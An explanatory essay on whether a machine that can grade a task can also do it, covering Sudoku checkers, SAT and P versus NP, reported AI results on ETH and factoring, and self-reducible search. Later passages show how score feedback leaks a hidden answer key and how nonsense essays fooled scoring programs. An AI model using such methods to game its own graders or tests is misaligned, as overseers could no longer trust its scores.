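# Automated grading and automated production: why accepting one need not mean accepting the other

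## What it means to grade a task and to produce it

Automated grading is the use of software to judge work. For example, a program might mark a multiple-choice sheet, run a student's code to see whether it works, or score an essay out of six. Automated production is the use of software to do the work itself. People often argue from one to the other, in two ways that sound alike.

One argument is about fairness. In *Can I Use A.I. to Grade My Students' Papers?*, Appiah (2024) answered a junior-high-school English teacher who was tempted to grade with AI while forbidding students to write with it. A student columnist in the school newspaper *Statesman* asked whether it is really unfair to write with a robot if a robot does some of the teaching.

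The other argument is about ability. Reich (2014), in *Computers Can Assess What Computers Do Best*, observed that computers are good at marking the quantitative and computational work they are also good at doing. He worried that teaching software would therefore be best at preparing students for things people no longer need to do. Stated generally, his observation becomes the grading-implies-production claim, that if a machine can grade a task, it can also do the task. Jampole, a commentator writing in 2013, made the same link a requirement, proposing that schools let software grade essays only once it can write one.

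### Good enough and permitted

Both arguments are about what is acceptable, which can mean either that a machine is good enough at the job or that the people in charge permit its use. Comparing its marks with those of trusted markers, or counting the puzzles it solves, can settle whether it is good enough. Permission depends on other things, such as what the work is for, what people owe each other and what rules the institution has adopted.

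Being good enough at a task and being allowed to do it are separate matters. A pocket calculator is good enough at multiplication, but a teacher may still ban it from a lesson on times tables. An examining board can also license a scoring program that marks badly. According to Just Tech's entry on *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum granted that artificial intelligence might be possible but maintained that people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers will always lack compassion and wisdom.

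Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, was more relaxed about machines as decision makers and wanted evidence of how they actually perform to carry much of the weight. Even he ended with a limit on permission. Computers, he concluded, should never choose human values and goals. (The later paper *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* disputes that this limit is workable, since values are already intertwined with the decisions computers make.)

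The two senses are related, since poor performance is usually a reason to refuse permission. Appiah draws on both in his reply to the teacher, which Jacobs summarises in *If teachers ban AI for students, can they use it for grading?* He argues that students need practice in writing but teachers don't need practice in grading, so what matters about the grading software is its reliability. But moving from one sense to the other requires an extra premise. Someone who argues that students may write with the machine because it grades well is assuming something about fairness that no accuracy figure can establish. It is also a mistake to infer from a school's grading policy that the software must be able to write, because a policy is not a test result. Jampole's rule needs an extra premise too, that only something able to write an essay should be trusted to grade one.

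### Checking, filling and deciding

We can use a Sudoku puzzle to define terms about ability exactly. The player gets a nine-by-nine grid with some digits printed in it and has to fill the rest so that every row, column and three-by-three block contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Norvig's *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle* (2006) gives the following example, with the puzzle on the left and its solution on the right. Letters name the rows and numbers name the columns.

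```
    1 2 3   4 5 6   7 8 9        1 2 3   4 5 6   7 8 9
A   4 . . | . . . | 8 . 5    A   4 1 7 | 3 6 9 | 8 2 5
B   . 3 . | . . . | . . .    B   6 3 2 | 1 5 8 | 9 4 7
C   . . . | 7 . . | . . .    C   9 5 8 | 7 2 4 | 3 1 6
    ------+-------+------        ------+-------+------
D   . 2 . | . . . | . 6 .    D   8 2 5 | 4 3 7 | 1 6 9
E   . . . | . 8 . | 4 . .    E   7 9 1 | 5 8 6 | 4 3 2
F   . . . | . 1 . | . . .    F   3 4 6 | 9 1 2 | 7 5 8
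    ------+-------+------        ------+-------+------
G   . . . | 6 . 3 | . 7 .    G   2 8 9 | 6 4 3 | 5 7 1
H   5 . . | 2 . . | . . .    H   5 7 3 | 2 9 1 | 6 8 4
I   1 . 4 | . . . | . . .    I   1 6 4 | 8 7 5 | 2 9 3
```

A *verifier*, or checker, is a procedure that takes a task and a proposed solution and determines whether the solution is correct. *The class NP*, by Crescenzi and Shaffer, describes one for Sudoku that confirms that the digit in each cell appears nowhere else in its row, column or block. Each cell shares a row, column or block with 20 others, so checking each pair once takes 810 comparisons. The checker also has to confirm that the 17 printed digits are still in place, or a correct solution to some other puzzle would pass. If a player handed in the right-hand grid but with a 6 in cell A2, it would fail, because A5 already holds a 6.

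Filling the left-hand grid is a *search problem*, the task of finding a solution that the verifier would accept. Goldreich (2005), in *On Teaching the Basics of Complexity Theory*, compares the two tasks using a relation R, here the set of all pairs (x, y) in which y is a correct solution to x. Checking means deciding whether a given pair (x, y) belongs to R. In searching, only x is given, and the task is to find a suitable y or report that there is none. Whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

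Solving this grid takes some ingenuity. Norvig's program begins by crossing out digits that a row, column or block already contains and by placing any digit that has only one possible cell left. That fills three cells and leaves 61 uncertain, with about 4.6 × 10<sup>38</sup> combinations of the remaining digits. The program then guesses a digit, works out the consequences and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It had to look at only 25 possibilities to solve this grid, and it solved a list of 95 hard puzzles in an average of 0.04 seconds each. A computer can therefore easily check and solve a Sudoku of this size, but it uses a different program for each task, and the checker has no code for guessing and backing up.

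The *decision problem* is the yes-or-no question of whether an acceptable solution exists, meaning some y for which (x, y) belongs to R. For the grid above the answer is yes, and the filled grid is a *witness*, evidence that lets a verifier confirm the yes. *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility* (Hadzilacos, 2025) explains that a program that solves the search problem also settles the decision problem. The answer is yes if the program returns a solution and no if it returns "none".

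A verifier alone does not settle the decision problem. It can check a solution only after someone proposes it, and a rejection shows just that this particular solution is wrong. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook asks how you know whether you have looked hard enough. Norvig found a good example of this difficulty among two million random puzzles.

```
    1 2 3   4 5 6   7 8 9
A   . . . | . . 5 | . 8 .
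B   . . . | 6 . 1 | . 4 3
C   . . . | . . . | . . .
    ------+-------+------
D   . 1 . | 5 . . | . . .
E   . . . | 1 . 6 | . . .
F   3 . . | . . . | . . 5
    ------+-------+------
G   5 3 . | . . . | . 6 1
H   . . . | . . . | . . 4
I   . . . | . . . | . . .
```

One Sudoku puzzle has no solution, even though none of its printed digits breaks a rule. Norvig's program took 1,439 seconds to establish this, compared with about a hundredth of a second for a typical random puzzle. Someone with only a verifier would have to submit every possible filling of the 64 empty cells, 9<sup>64</sup> or roughly 10<sup>61</sup> of them, and see each one rejected.

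In this case, a short argument shows that the grid cannot be completed. Columns 4 and 6 already contain 1, 5 and 6 in their upper parts, so in the bottom middle block those three digits must all go in column 5. Row G also contains all three, which rules out G5 and leaves only two cells, H5 and I5, for three digits. But somebody had to find this argument, and the procedure for checking filled grids does not supply it.

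### Three kinds of grader

The Sudoku verifier is an *exact checker*, meaning it applies the definition of a correct solution directly to the work. Cook gives another example: a student's solution to a differential equation can be checked by substituting it into the equation, however the student found it. An exact checker doesn't need a method for finding the solution.

Other graders compare the work with an *answer key*, a stored solution, test suite or rubric that lets a grader mark work it could not have produced. A Sudoku solution printed at the back of a magazine is a key, and a grader can compare 81 digits with it without knowing the rules of the game. The comparison goes wrong when a task has several right answers and the key contains only one. One of Norvig's random puzzles had no 1 or 7 among its printed digits, so swapping all the 1s and 7s in any solution produced another. His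 program found 13 different solutions to that puzzle, and a grader whose key contained one of them would mark the other twelve wrong.

A good answer key makes grading much easier because it gives the grader an answer that someone else worked out. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, notes that anyone with the key can easily mark a competition mathematics answer, and that test cases with ample coverage do much the same for code that would be tedious to read. Kim, in *Rethinking verifiability*, adds that without the key, checking such a mathematics answer becomes almost as hard as working it out.

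Essays have no rule of correctness and no single right version, so the essay-scoring programs of the 2010s were *statistical predictors* of human marks. People first graded a sample, at least a hundred essays by Reich's account. *Machine Grading and Moral Learning* (Schulz 2014) describes the software that edX, the online-course venture of Harvard and MIT, announced in 2013. The program related measurable features of the text, such as the presence of particular terms, to the marks people had given. It then predicted the score a human grader would assign to a new essay and gave a figure for its confidence. Reich judged such predictions about as reliable as the human graders of standardized tests, though weaker on short pieces. A post on the education blog e-Literate defended one of these scorers, LightSIDE, by saying that it "doesn't read essays – it describes them".

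A language model can grade in more than one of these ways. It compares the essay with an answer key when its instructions include one, but does something closer to prediction when given only the essay.

### The claim and its hidden premises

With these terms in hand, the grading-implies-production claim looks like this when someone writes it out in full:

1. A machine grades task T reliably.
2. Grading T reliably takes an understanding of what makes work on T good.
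3. Anyone with a reliable grader can turn its verdicts into a search: propose some work, grade it, and keep or improve whatever scores well.
4. Doing T means delivering a product that would earn a good grade.
5. Therefore a machine can do T.

People who make the argument usually state only the first premise and the conclusion. A defender could drop the premise about understanding if the premise about search were strong enough, because a search may find good work that no part of the system understands.

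It is easiest to credit a grader with understanding a task when it marks by redoing the task. Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum often takes as much effort as working it out. A machine that checks the sum by adding the numbers can therefore add. Reich reasoned similarly that computers can tell whether a student has solved an equation because they are good at solving equations. But of the six parts of mathematical modelling in the US Common Core school standards, which range from finding the problem to explaining the reasoning, he thought computers could reliably assess only the calculation of answers. He thought this was also the only part they did better than people.

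The premise is much harder to grant for essay-scoring programs. Education Week (2014) reported that Les Perelman, a critic of such programs, submitted an essay of incoherent nonsense as an experiment and got 5.4 out of 6, placing it in the 90th percentile. He concluded that the programs were not grading human communication at all.

The premise about search has its best-known defence in Wei's essay, which he wrote with reinforcement learning in mind, a method of training in which a model attempts a task many times and the training makes well-scored attempts more likely. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he predicts that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Easy, for Wei, covers five conditions:

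- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the verdict tracks quality closely;
- the grader can rank solutions as better and worse, beyond passing or failing them.

His favourite example is Google's AlphaEvolve, which guesses and checks to improve its answers to problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons.

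Wei and Reich make different claims. Reich described what the same machines could both grade and do in 2014. Wei predicts that where a good grader exists, people will be able to use it to build a separate system that does the task. This prediction can still apply when the grader relies on an answer key, because the grader need not be able to do the task itself.

How well a verdict can guide a search depends on what else the searcher has. Norvig calculated that if a million very fast processors, with 1,024 cores each, had been trying combinations for his first Sudoku puzzle one by one since the origin of the universe, they would now be almost 1% done. His program succeeds because the rules of Sudoku also expose contradictions in half-filled grids, so it can rule out an enormous number of fillings after one bad guess. A simple yes or no on finished work gives no such help, so something else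 has to supply good candidates. The grades also have to stay accurate when a search is optimizing for them. A search guided by the program that Perelman tested could well have produced more nonsense.

The remaining premise is that people want the product. Schulz, who teaches philosophy, rejects this for student essays. He does not give a plagiarised paper the grade he would give an original one, even if the texts are identical word for word, because the plagiarised paper does not represent the student's thinking. A teacher writing in Edutopia (2026) uses AI for much of her own preparation but still expects her students to write without it, because she values the process most in learning to write.

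For some tasks, however, the product is all that anyone wants. Reich (2024) was delighted when an MIT student told him about using a language model to format papers in LaTeX, the typesetting code common in the sciences. He thought nothing important would be lost if no student ever had to think about LaTeX formatting again. But he thinks people still need to learn single-digit multiplication, even though computers do it easily.

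## Satisfiability: solutions that are quick to check and slow to find

Norvig's program solves even hard Sudoku puzzles in a fraction of a second, so nine-by-nine grids reveal little about how much harder it can be to find a solution than to check one. Computer scientists study that question with a plainer puzzle called *satisfiability*, or SAT. The player gets a formula whose variables can each be true or false, and has to choose values that make the whole formula true. Here is a small example:

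(x<sub>1</sub> or x<sub>2</sub>) and (not x<sub>1</sub> or x<sub>3</sub>) and (not x<sub>2</sub> or not x<sub>3</sub>)

Each bracket is a *clause*, and the formula is true if every clause contains at least one true entry. Suppose someone proposes that x<sub>1</sub> is true, x<sub>2</sub> false and x<sub>3</sub> true. The first clause holds because x<sub>1</sub> is true, the second because x<sub>3</sub> is true and the third because x<sub>2</sub> is false, so the assignment passes. Three variables allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments, and two of them pass.

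| x<sub>1</sub> | x<sub>2</sub> | x<sub>3</sub> | First clause to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | third |
| true | true | false | second |
| true | false | true | none |
| true | false | false | second |
| false | true | true | third |
| false | true | false | none |
| false | false | true | first |
| false | false | false | first |

Each additional variable doubles the length of this table. With 100 variables it would have 2<sup>100</sup> rows, about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, and a computer that tested a billion rows a second would need 40 trillion years to test them all. Checking a single row is still quick. If the formula has 400 clauses with three entries each, the checker looks up at most 1,200 values.

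The small formula can be solved without writing out the table. Suppose x<sub>1</sub> is true. Then the second clause forces x<sub>3</sub> to be true, the third forces x<sub>2</sub> to be false, and the formula is satisfied. This method is quick whenever no clause has more than two entries. A guess either leads to a contradiction, which proves that the variable must have the opposite value, or satisfies every clause it touches, so the program never has to revise it later. When clauses have three entries, ruling out one still leaves a choice between the other two, so the program has to make more guesses. The consultant John D. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, notes that the two-entry version has a quick algorithm, but nobody knows whether one exists for the three-entry version, 3-SAT.

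### P, NP and the hardest problems in NP

Here, a program is quick if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n<sup>2</sup> or n<sup>3</sup>. For n = 100, n<sup>3</sup> is a million, while 2<sup>n</sup> has 31 digits.

P is the class of decision problems that some program answers quickly. NP is the class of decision problems that have a quick verifier V of the following kind:

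- if the answer for input x is yes, there is a witness y, no longer than a fixed power of the length of x, for which V accepts the pair (x, y);
- if the answer is no, V rejects (x, y) for every y.

SAT is in NP, with a satisfying assignment as the witness. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a verifier can ignore the witness and solve the problem itself. The definition of NP requires no evidence when the answer is no, so someone who believes that a formula with 100 variables has no solution may have no short proof of it.

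SAT has a special place in NP because other problems can be translated into it. A Sudoku can be written as a formula with one variable for each statement of the form "this cell contains this digit", which makes 81 × 9 = 729 variables. In the formula, 81 clauses require each cell to hold at least one digit, 7,290 clauses stop any two cells that share a row, column or block from holding the same digit, and 17 more fix the digits printed in the first example grid. An assignment that satisfies all of these clauses is a solved grid, so a SAT program can solve Sudoku without any code specific to Sudoku.

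In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that such a translation exists for every problem in NP. They translated the verifier, a program that takes a limited number of simple steps. Some variables stand for the contents of the computer's memory at each step, and clauses require each step to follow correctly from the one before. A last clause requires the verifier to accept. The formula does not fix the witness, so it has a solution exactly when the verifier would accept some witness.

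A problem is *NP-complete* if it is in NP and every problem in NP translates into it quickly. 3-SAT is NP-complete, since extra variables can break long clauses into clauses of three. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives more examples, including finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other and colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. Tens of thousands of such problems translate into one another, so either all of them have quick algorithms or none does.

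The claim that every task with a quick exact checker and reasonably short solutions also has a quick producer is true if P = NP and false otherwise. If P = NP, then for every such task some program quickly finds a solution or reports that there is none. (P concerns yes-or-no questions, but a program that answers them for SAT can also build a solution by answering a series of them.) If P ≠ NP, then SAT is a counterexample, because it has a quick checker but no program that quickly solves every formula.

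Even if the general claim is false, it can hold for particular tasks, as it does for formulas with two entries per clause. If it is true, the producer might still be too slow to use, since a running time of n<sup>1000</sup> also counts as quick. In *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, Basu and Sabin (2026) quote Nicky Mouha, a former government cryptographer, who says that a proof of P = NP would make almost all encryption breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice.

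### Every exact checker yields a producer

Levin also found a way to turn any exact checker into a producer, whether or not P = NP. His method, called *universal search*, lists all possible computer programs and runs them side by side on the task, giving the first program half of the computer's time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on. Whenever a program prints something, the search runs the checker on it, and it stops when the checker accepts. Most of the programs are gibberish, but any program that can solve the task is on the list and eventually gets enough time to finish.

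Suppose the program at position k would find a solution in t steps, including the time to check it. It gets 1/2<sup>k</sup> of the computer's time, so Levin's universal search finishes within about 2<sup>k</sup> × t steps. The factor 2<sup>k</sup> can be enormous, but it does not grow with the size of the puzzle. If we ignore constant factors, as mathematicians do, universal search is therefore as fast as the best program for the task, including programs that nobody has thought of yet. If P = NP, universal search already finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time, although nobody has proved that it does.

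The constant factor makes universal search impractical. A more efficient version gives each program a share of the running time that depends on its length, about 1/2<sup>L</sup> for a program of L bits. A program of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, would still run about 10<sup>301</sup> times slower than it would alone. Universal search also never stops when there is no solution, unless an exhaustive search runs alongside it to show that none exists.

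Levin's procedure establishes one premise of the claim that automated grading implies automated production. Anyone with an exact checker can use its results to run a search that will succeed if a solution exists. The remaining dispute is over how long the search takes.

### The cost of solving 3-SAT

For 3-SAT, researchers spent four decades reducing the number of steps needed to find a solution. Cook describes a branching method from 1985, and the web page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* traces the later records. The step counts below leave out smaller factors, such as the length of the formula.

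| Method | Time for n variables | Steps for 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 2<sup>n</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Monien and Speckenmeyer's branching (1985) | 1.618<sup>n</sup> | 7.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Schöning's random walk (1999) | 1.334<sup>n</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| PPSZ, with the analysis of July 2026 | 1.307<sup>n</sup> | 4.3 × 10<sup>11</sup> |

PPSZ, named after the initials of its four inventors, is an efficient form of guessing and checking. The program goes through the variables in random order. If a limited amount of reasoning forces a variable's value, the program uses that value, and otherwise it flips a coin. One pass is fast but usually fails, so the program repeats the process until the checker accepts the result. The whole gain over exhaustive search comes from the reasoning, which makes each guess far more likely to succeed than a blind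 one. By 2026 progress on this approach had nearly stopped, and an improvement that July changed only the eighth decimal place.

Many researchers suspected that there was a limit to these improvements. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow restates the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, or ETH, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. ETH is the conjecture that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps in the worst case. The corresponding figure is 1 for exhaustive search, about 0.69 for the 1985 method and about 0.39 for PPSZ. If ETH is true, people could keep lowering this figure but could not bring it arbitrarily close to zero. ETH is stronger than P ≠ NP, which requires only that 3-SAT take longer than any fixed power of n.

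ETH is false. OpenAI announced a refutation by one of its models on 26 October 2026. A day later, *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presented an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found on 16 October without human input. Both companies supplied machine-checked proofs. Both algorithms also count a formula's solutions, whereas ETH concerned only deciding whether it has any.

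Apart from a polynomial factor, the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is 2 raised to a constant times n × (log log n)/√(log n). The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for every constant c above zero. Cook quotes a simplified proof by Shiva Kintali, which shows more directly that for every ε above zero there is an algorithm that takes 2<sup>εn</sup> steps, times a factor that is polynomial in the size of the formula. A month later Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported an 18-page self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who had used ChatGPT extensively to explore constructions.

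The fraction shrinks very slowly, however. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.66 when n is 2<sup>100</sup> and still 0.13 when n is 2<sup>10,000</sup>. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from the paper's own settings that OpenAI's algorithm just tries all the assignments on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, and no computer could store a formula so large. For any formula that someone could write down, PPSZ gives a much better guarantee than OpenAI's algorithm.

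The result does not carry over to the rest of NP either, even though 3-SAT is NP-complete, because translations add variables, as when 81 Sudoku cells became 729 variables. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities, take roughly 2<sup>n</sup> steps. Translating it into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new algorithm would take longer than that. Fortnow calculates that to make all of NP subexponential, an algorithm would have to solve 3-SAT in time 2<sup>n<sup>o(1)</sup></sup>, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, and nobody has come close to that.

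The refutation therefore shows that researchers were wrong about how the time needed to find solutions grows as puzzles become arbitrarily large, but it doesn't make any real puzzle faster to solve. It also undermines many other results that relied on ETH to show that various problems were hard. Those problems may still be hard, but the arguments no longer prove it.

### Opinion on P versus NP after VP ≠ VNP

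Evidence in the opposite direction came four weeks later. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s. OpenAI published its own proof later that day.

The conjecture concerns two quantities with similar formulas. For a two-by-two grid of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For an n-by-n grid, both add up the same n! products, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. Because of these minus signs, subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so a computer can compute it quickly by clearing most of the grid to zeros in about n<sup>3</sup> operations. The permanent has no such shortcut. VP contains, roughly, what small circuits of additions and multiplications can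 compute, including the determinant, and VNP is a larger class that also contains the permanent.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic proved that a circuit for the permanent needs at least exp(Ω((log n)<sup>4/3</sup>)) gates, where the Ω hides a constant, and that OpenAI proved the same with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Any fixed power n<sup>k</sup> equals exp(k log n), and (log n)<sup>4/3</sup> eventually outgrows k log n for every k, so no polynomial-size circuit can compute the permanent. The best known circuits need about 2<sup>n</sup> gates, far more than these lower bounds.

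These circuits can only add and multiply. A proof of P ≠ NP would have to rule out quick programs of any kind, and Fortnow points out that this includes every neural network with every setting of its weights.

Two of the most surprising results in the field's history changed Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP by only a point or two. He had put it at 97%, lowered it to 95% when ETH was refuted, and raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved. He therefore gives about a 4% chance to the general claim that quick exact checking implies quick finding.

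People who think P ≠ NP is probably true disagree about when it will be proved. Basu and Sabin report that Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof was not far off. Fortnow wrote on 3 December that he still believed P ≠ NP but expected no proof in his lifetime, by human or machine. He compared using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the moon. A reader named Patrick replied that AI may soon do hundreds of years' worth of mathematics in months, so Fortnow was in effect betting that centuries of human effort would not produce a proof.

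Recent results give some support to both sides. Aaronson (2026) noted in October that P ≠ NP was missing from the 372 results OpenAI had just released, "surely not for lack of trying". But he had never expected some of the bounds that followed in November to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. P versus NP remains open as of early December 2026.

### Factoring

Factoring also has an exact checker, and a great deal of money depends on factoring being hard. Checking that 8,051 = 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Finding those factors by trial division takes 23 divisions, one for each prime from 2 to 83. Better methods exist for large numbers, but no publicly known method for ordinary computers runs in polynomial time, as membership in P requires.

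RSA encryption relies on this difference. The owner of an RSA key chooses two large primes, keeps them secret and publishes their product. Anyone who can factor the product can read the owner's messages. The owner never has to factor it because they chose the primes themselves.

Researchers measure how hard factoring is by trying to factor numbers from a published list of challenges. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu announced the factors of RSA-260, which has 862 bits, on 3 September 2026. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to factor RSA-896, which has 896 bits, or 270 digits. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and its two 135-digit factors. A reader can partly check the result by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, which multiply to 449,391, so the full product must end in 391, as RSA-896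 does. A computer can do the full multiplication almost instantly.

Finding the factors took ten days on many graphics processors, equivalent to about 30 years on one, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. Claude adapted existing factoring software to those processors, so the record came from better engineering of a known method. The keys in common use have 2,048 bits. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* extrapolates that factoring one would be about 3.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> times harder, or roughly a trillion processor-years. That estimate is rough, but Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also puts such keys beyond the reach of ordinary computers. In November, Google DeepMind's agents made attacks on old 1,024-bit keys cheaper, but Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports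 that longer keys remain secure.

All these figures assume the best published methods. Nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete, so someone could find a quick factoring algorithm even if P ≠ NP. Rumours were common in late November that AI companies already had one. Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, takes them seriously because earlier rumours about mathematical breakthroughs proved correct, though he has no specific information about a break that would endanger current systems.

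### Typical cases and work without an exact checker

P ≠ NP is a statement about the worst case. If it is true, every quick program would fail on some formulas, but we couldn't tell from that alone which ones or how often they come up. It therefore wouldn't guarantee that an encryption system is secure, because that requires nearly all of its keys to be hard to break. Engineers might also still be able to solve the SAT formulas that come from real designs quickly.

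Engineers routinely use SAT programs to solve formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables that describe computer chips or software. These programs guess and back up much as Norvig's Sudoku program does, but they also work out which combination of guesses caused each contradiction and add a clause forbidding it, so that they do not repeat the mistake. Real formulas tend to have enough structure for this to work, although the programs fail on some small artificial ones. Fortnow expects that P ≠ NP could be true even if we have solvers and neural networks "that work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

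The theory also describes what happens as puzzles grow without limit, so it implies nothing about puzzles of one fixed size. For example, there are only finitely many nine-by-nine Sudoku grids, so a large enough table of answers would solve them all.

Most human work falls outside the theory for a different reason. Essays and lesson plans, for example, have no exact checker to serve as the verifier V in the definition of NP, so we could not learn from either answer to P versus NP whether a machine that grades essays can write them. If P = NP and we used an essay-scoring program as V, some program would quickly find a top-scoring text, but that text might be as incoherent as Perelman's.

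## Search from decision: when a grader's replies reveal the solution

The checker for a satisfiability formula needs a complete assignment before it can report anything. Suppose someone has a program for the decision problem, which takes only the formula and reports whether a satisfying assignment exists, without showing one. Computer scientists call such a program an *oracle* when they use it without knowing how it works. Anyone who can query it repeatedly can find a complete satisfying assignment, if one exists.

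### Fixing one variable at a time

The method uses a property of formulas that Hemaspaandra (2019), in *The Power of Self-Reducibility*, traces to work by Schnorr and by Meyer and Paterson in the 1970s. A formula has a solution exactly when it has one with x<sub>1</sub> true or one with x<sub>1</sub> false:

F(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>) is satisfiable ⇔ F(true, x<sub>2</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>) is satisfiable or F(false, x<sub>2</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>) is satisfiable

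Substituting a value for x<sub>1</sub> leaves a formula with one fewer variable, which the oracle can also test. A problem that breaks into smaller questions of the same kind in this way is *self-reducible*. Here is the method applied to the three-clause formula from the previous section, (x<sub>1</sub> or x<sub>2</sub>) and (not x<sub>1</sub> or x<sub>3</sub>) and (not x<sub>2</sub> or not x<sub>3</sub>).

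| Values put in | What remains to satisfy | Reply | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all three clauses | yes | a solution exists |
| x<sub>1</sub> true | x<sub>3</sub> and (not x<sub>2</sub> or not x<sub>3</sub>) | yes | keep x<sub>1</sub> true |
| x<sub>1</sub> true, x<sub>2</sub> true | x<sub>3</sub> and not x<sub>3</sub> | no | x<sub>2</sub> must be false |
| x<sub>1</sub> true, x<sub>2</sub> false, x<sub>3</sub> true | nothing | yes | keep x<sub>3</sub> true |

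The searcher ends with true, false, true, one of the two solutions. After the no in the third row, the searcher doesn't need to ask whether x<sub>2</sub> can be false, because the reply before it showed that one of the two values works. A searcher who tried false first each time would have found the other solution.

Solving a formula with 100 variables takes one opening question and 100 more, while trying every assignment could mean checking up to 2<sup>100</sup> candidates. *Efficiently Listing Projected Trees, and Equivalence of Listing and Enumeration* (2026) gives the general running time. If a decision takes time f, preparing a smaller question takes time s, and there are d values to fix, the search takes time proportional to (f + s) × d, provided that smaller questions don't take longer than larger ones. A program that could decide any 100-variable formula in a second would therefore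 find a solution in about two minutes.

An oracle of this kind is much more useful than a verifier because it can evaluate partial solutions as well as finished ones. The first Sudoku example had 64 empty cells. An oracle that reported whether a partly filled grid could still be completed would reveal the solution in at most 64 × 8 = 512 queries, since a cell that cannot hold eight of the digits must hold the ninth.

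The searcher has to ask the questions in order. If it asked at the outset whether the small formula has a solution with x<sub>1</sub> true, one with x<sub>2</sub> true and one with x<sub>3</sub> true, all three replies would be yes. But setting all three to true breaks the third clause, because the replies refer to two different solutions. In *Are Search and Decision Problems Computationally Equivalent?*, Karp, Upfal and Wigderson (1985) answered yes for computers that work step by step, but found the answer "not so clear" for many processors working at once.

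The replies must also be right. If each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all 100 would be right only about 37% of the time. The ordinary checker would catch a bad assignment at the end but not show which reply was wrong. *Average-Case Complexity*, a survey of how hard problems are on typical inputs, describes a more careful reduction for oracles that are right on most inputs but not all.

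### Why it works for every NP-complete problem

Some problems have their own version of the method. To find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, a searcher with an oracle can remove users one at a time, asking after each removal whether the remaining users still include such a group. If they don't, the searcher puts that user back. After one question per user, only the 300 are left.

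A general argument covers all the other NP-complete problems. Suppose the oracle reports whether a map can be coloured with three colours, and the searcher wants the colouring itself. The Cook–Levin translation turns the checker for colourings into a formula in which some of the variables encode the colouring. The searcher fixes these variables one at a time. The oracle accepts only maps, but because map colouring is NP-complete, the searcher can translate each shortened formula into a map and ask about that. Once every variable has a value, the searcher reads off the colouring. *The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) defines a translation of this kind that carries solutions across, a *Levin reduction*, as three quick programs, one that translates the task and two that translate solutions, one in each direction.

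Complexity theorists can therefore usually learn how hard a search problem is by studying its yes-or-no version. Hemaspaandra (2017) states in *Computational Social Choice and Computational Complexity* that the two versions are equally hard, up to a polynomial, for almost all natural problems. For NP-complete tasks, the ability to grade does imply the ability to produce if "grading" means telling quickly whether unfinished work can still be completed. Real graders seldom do that, but many reveal more than a pass or fail.

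### A multiple-choice test with a hidden key

A test has 40 questions with four options each. The grader has an answer key, and the searcher knows nothing about the subject. If the grader reports only whether all the answers are correct, each failure rules out just one of the 4<sup>40</sup> (about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>) possible keys. Trying them all at a billion submissions a second would take 38 million years.

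If the grader returns the total score instead, the searcher can start by answering A to every question. Suppose this scores 11. The searcher then changes one answer at a time, changing it back to A before moving on.

| Change to the all-A paper | Score | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| question 1 to B | 10 | the answer to question 1 is A |
| question 2 to B | 11 | the answer to question 2 is C or D |
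| question 2 to C | 11 | the answer to question 2 is D |
| question 3 to B | 12 | the answer to question 3 is B |

No question needs more than two changes, so the searcher has the whole key after at most 1 + 2 × 40 = 81 submissions. If the four letters are equally common in the key, the average is 61.

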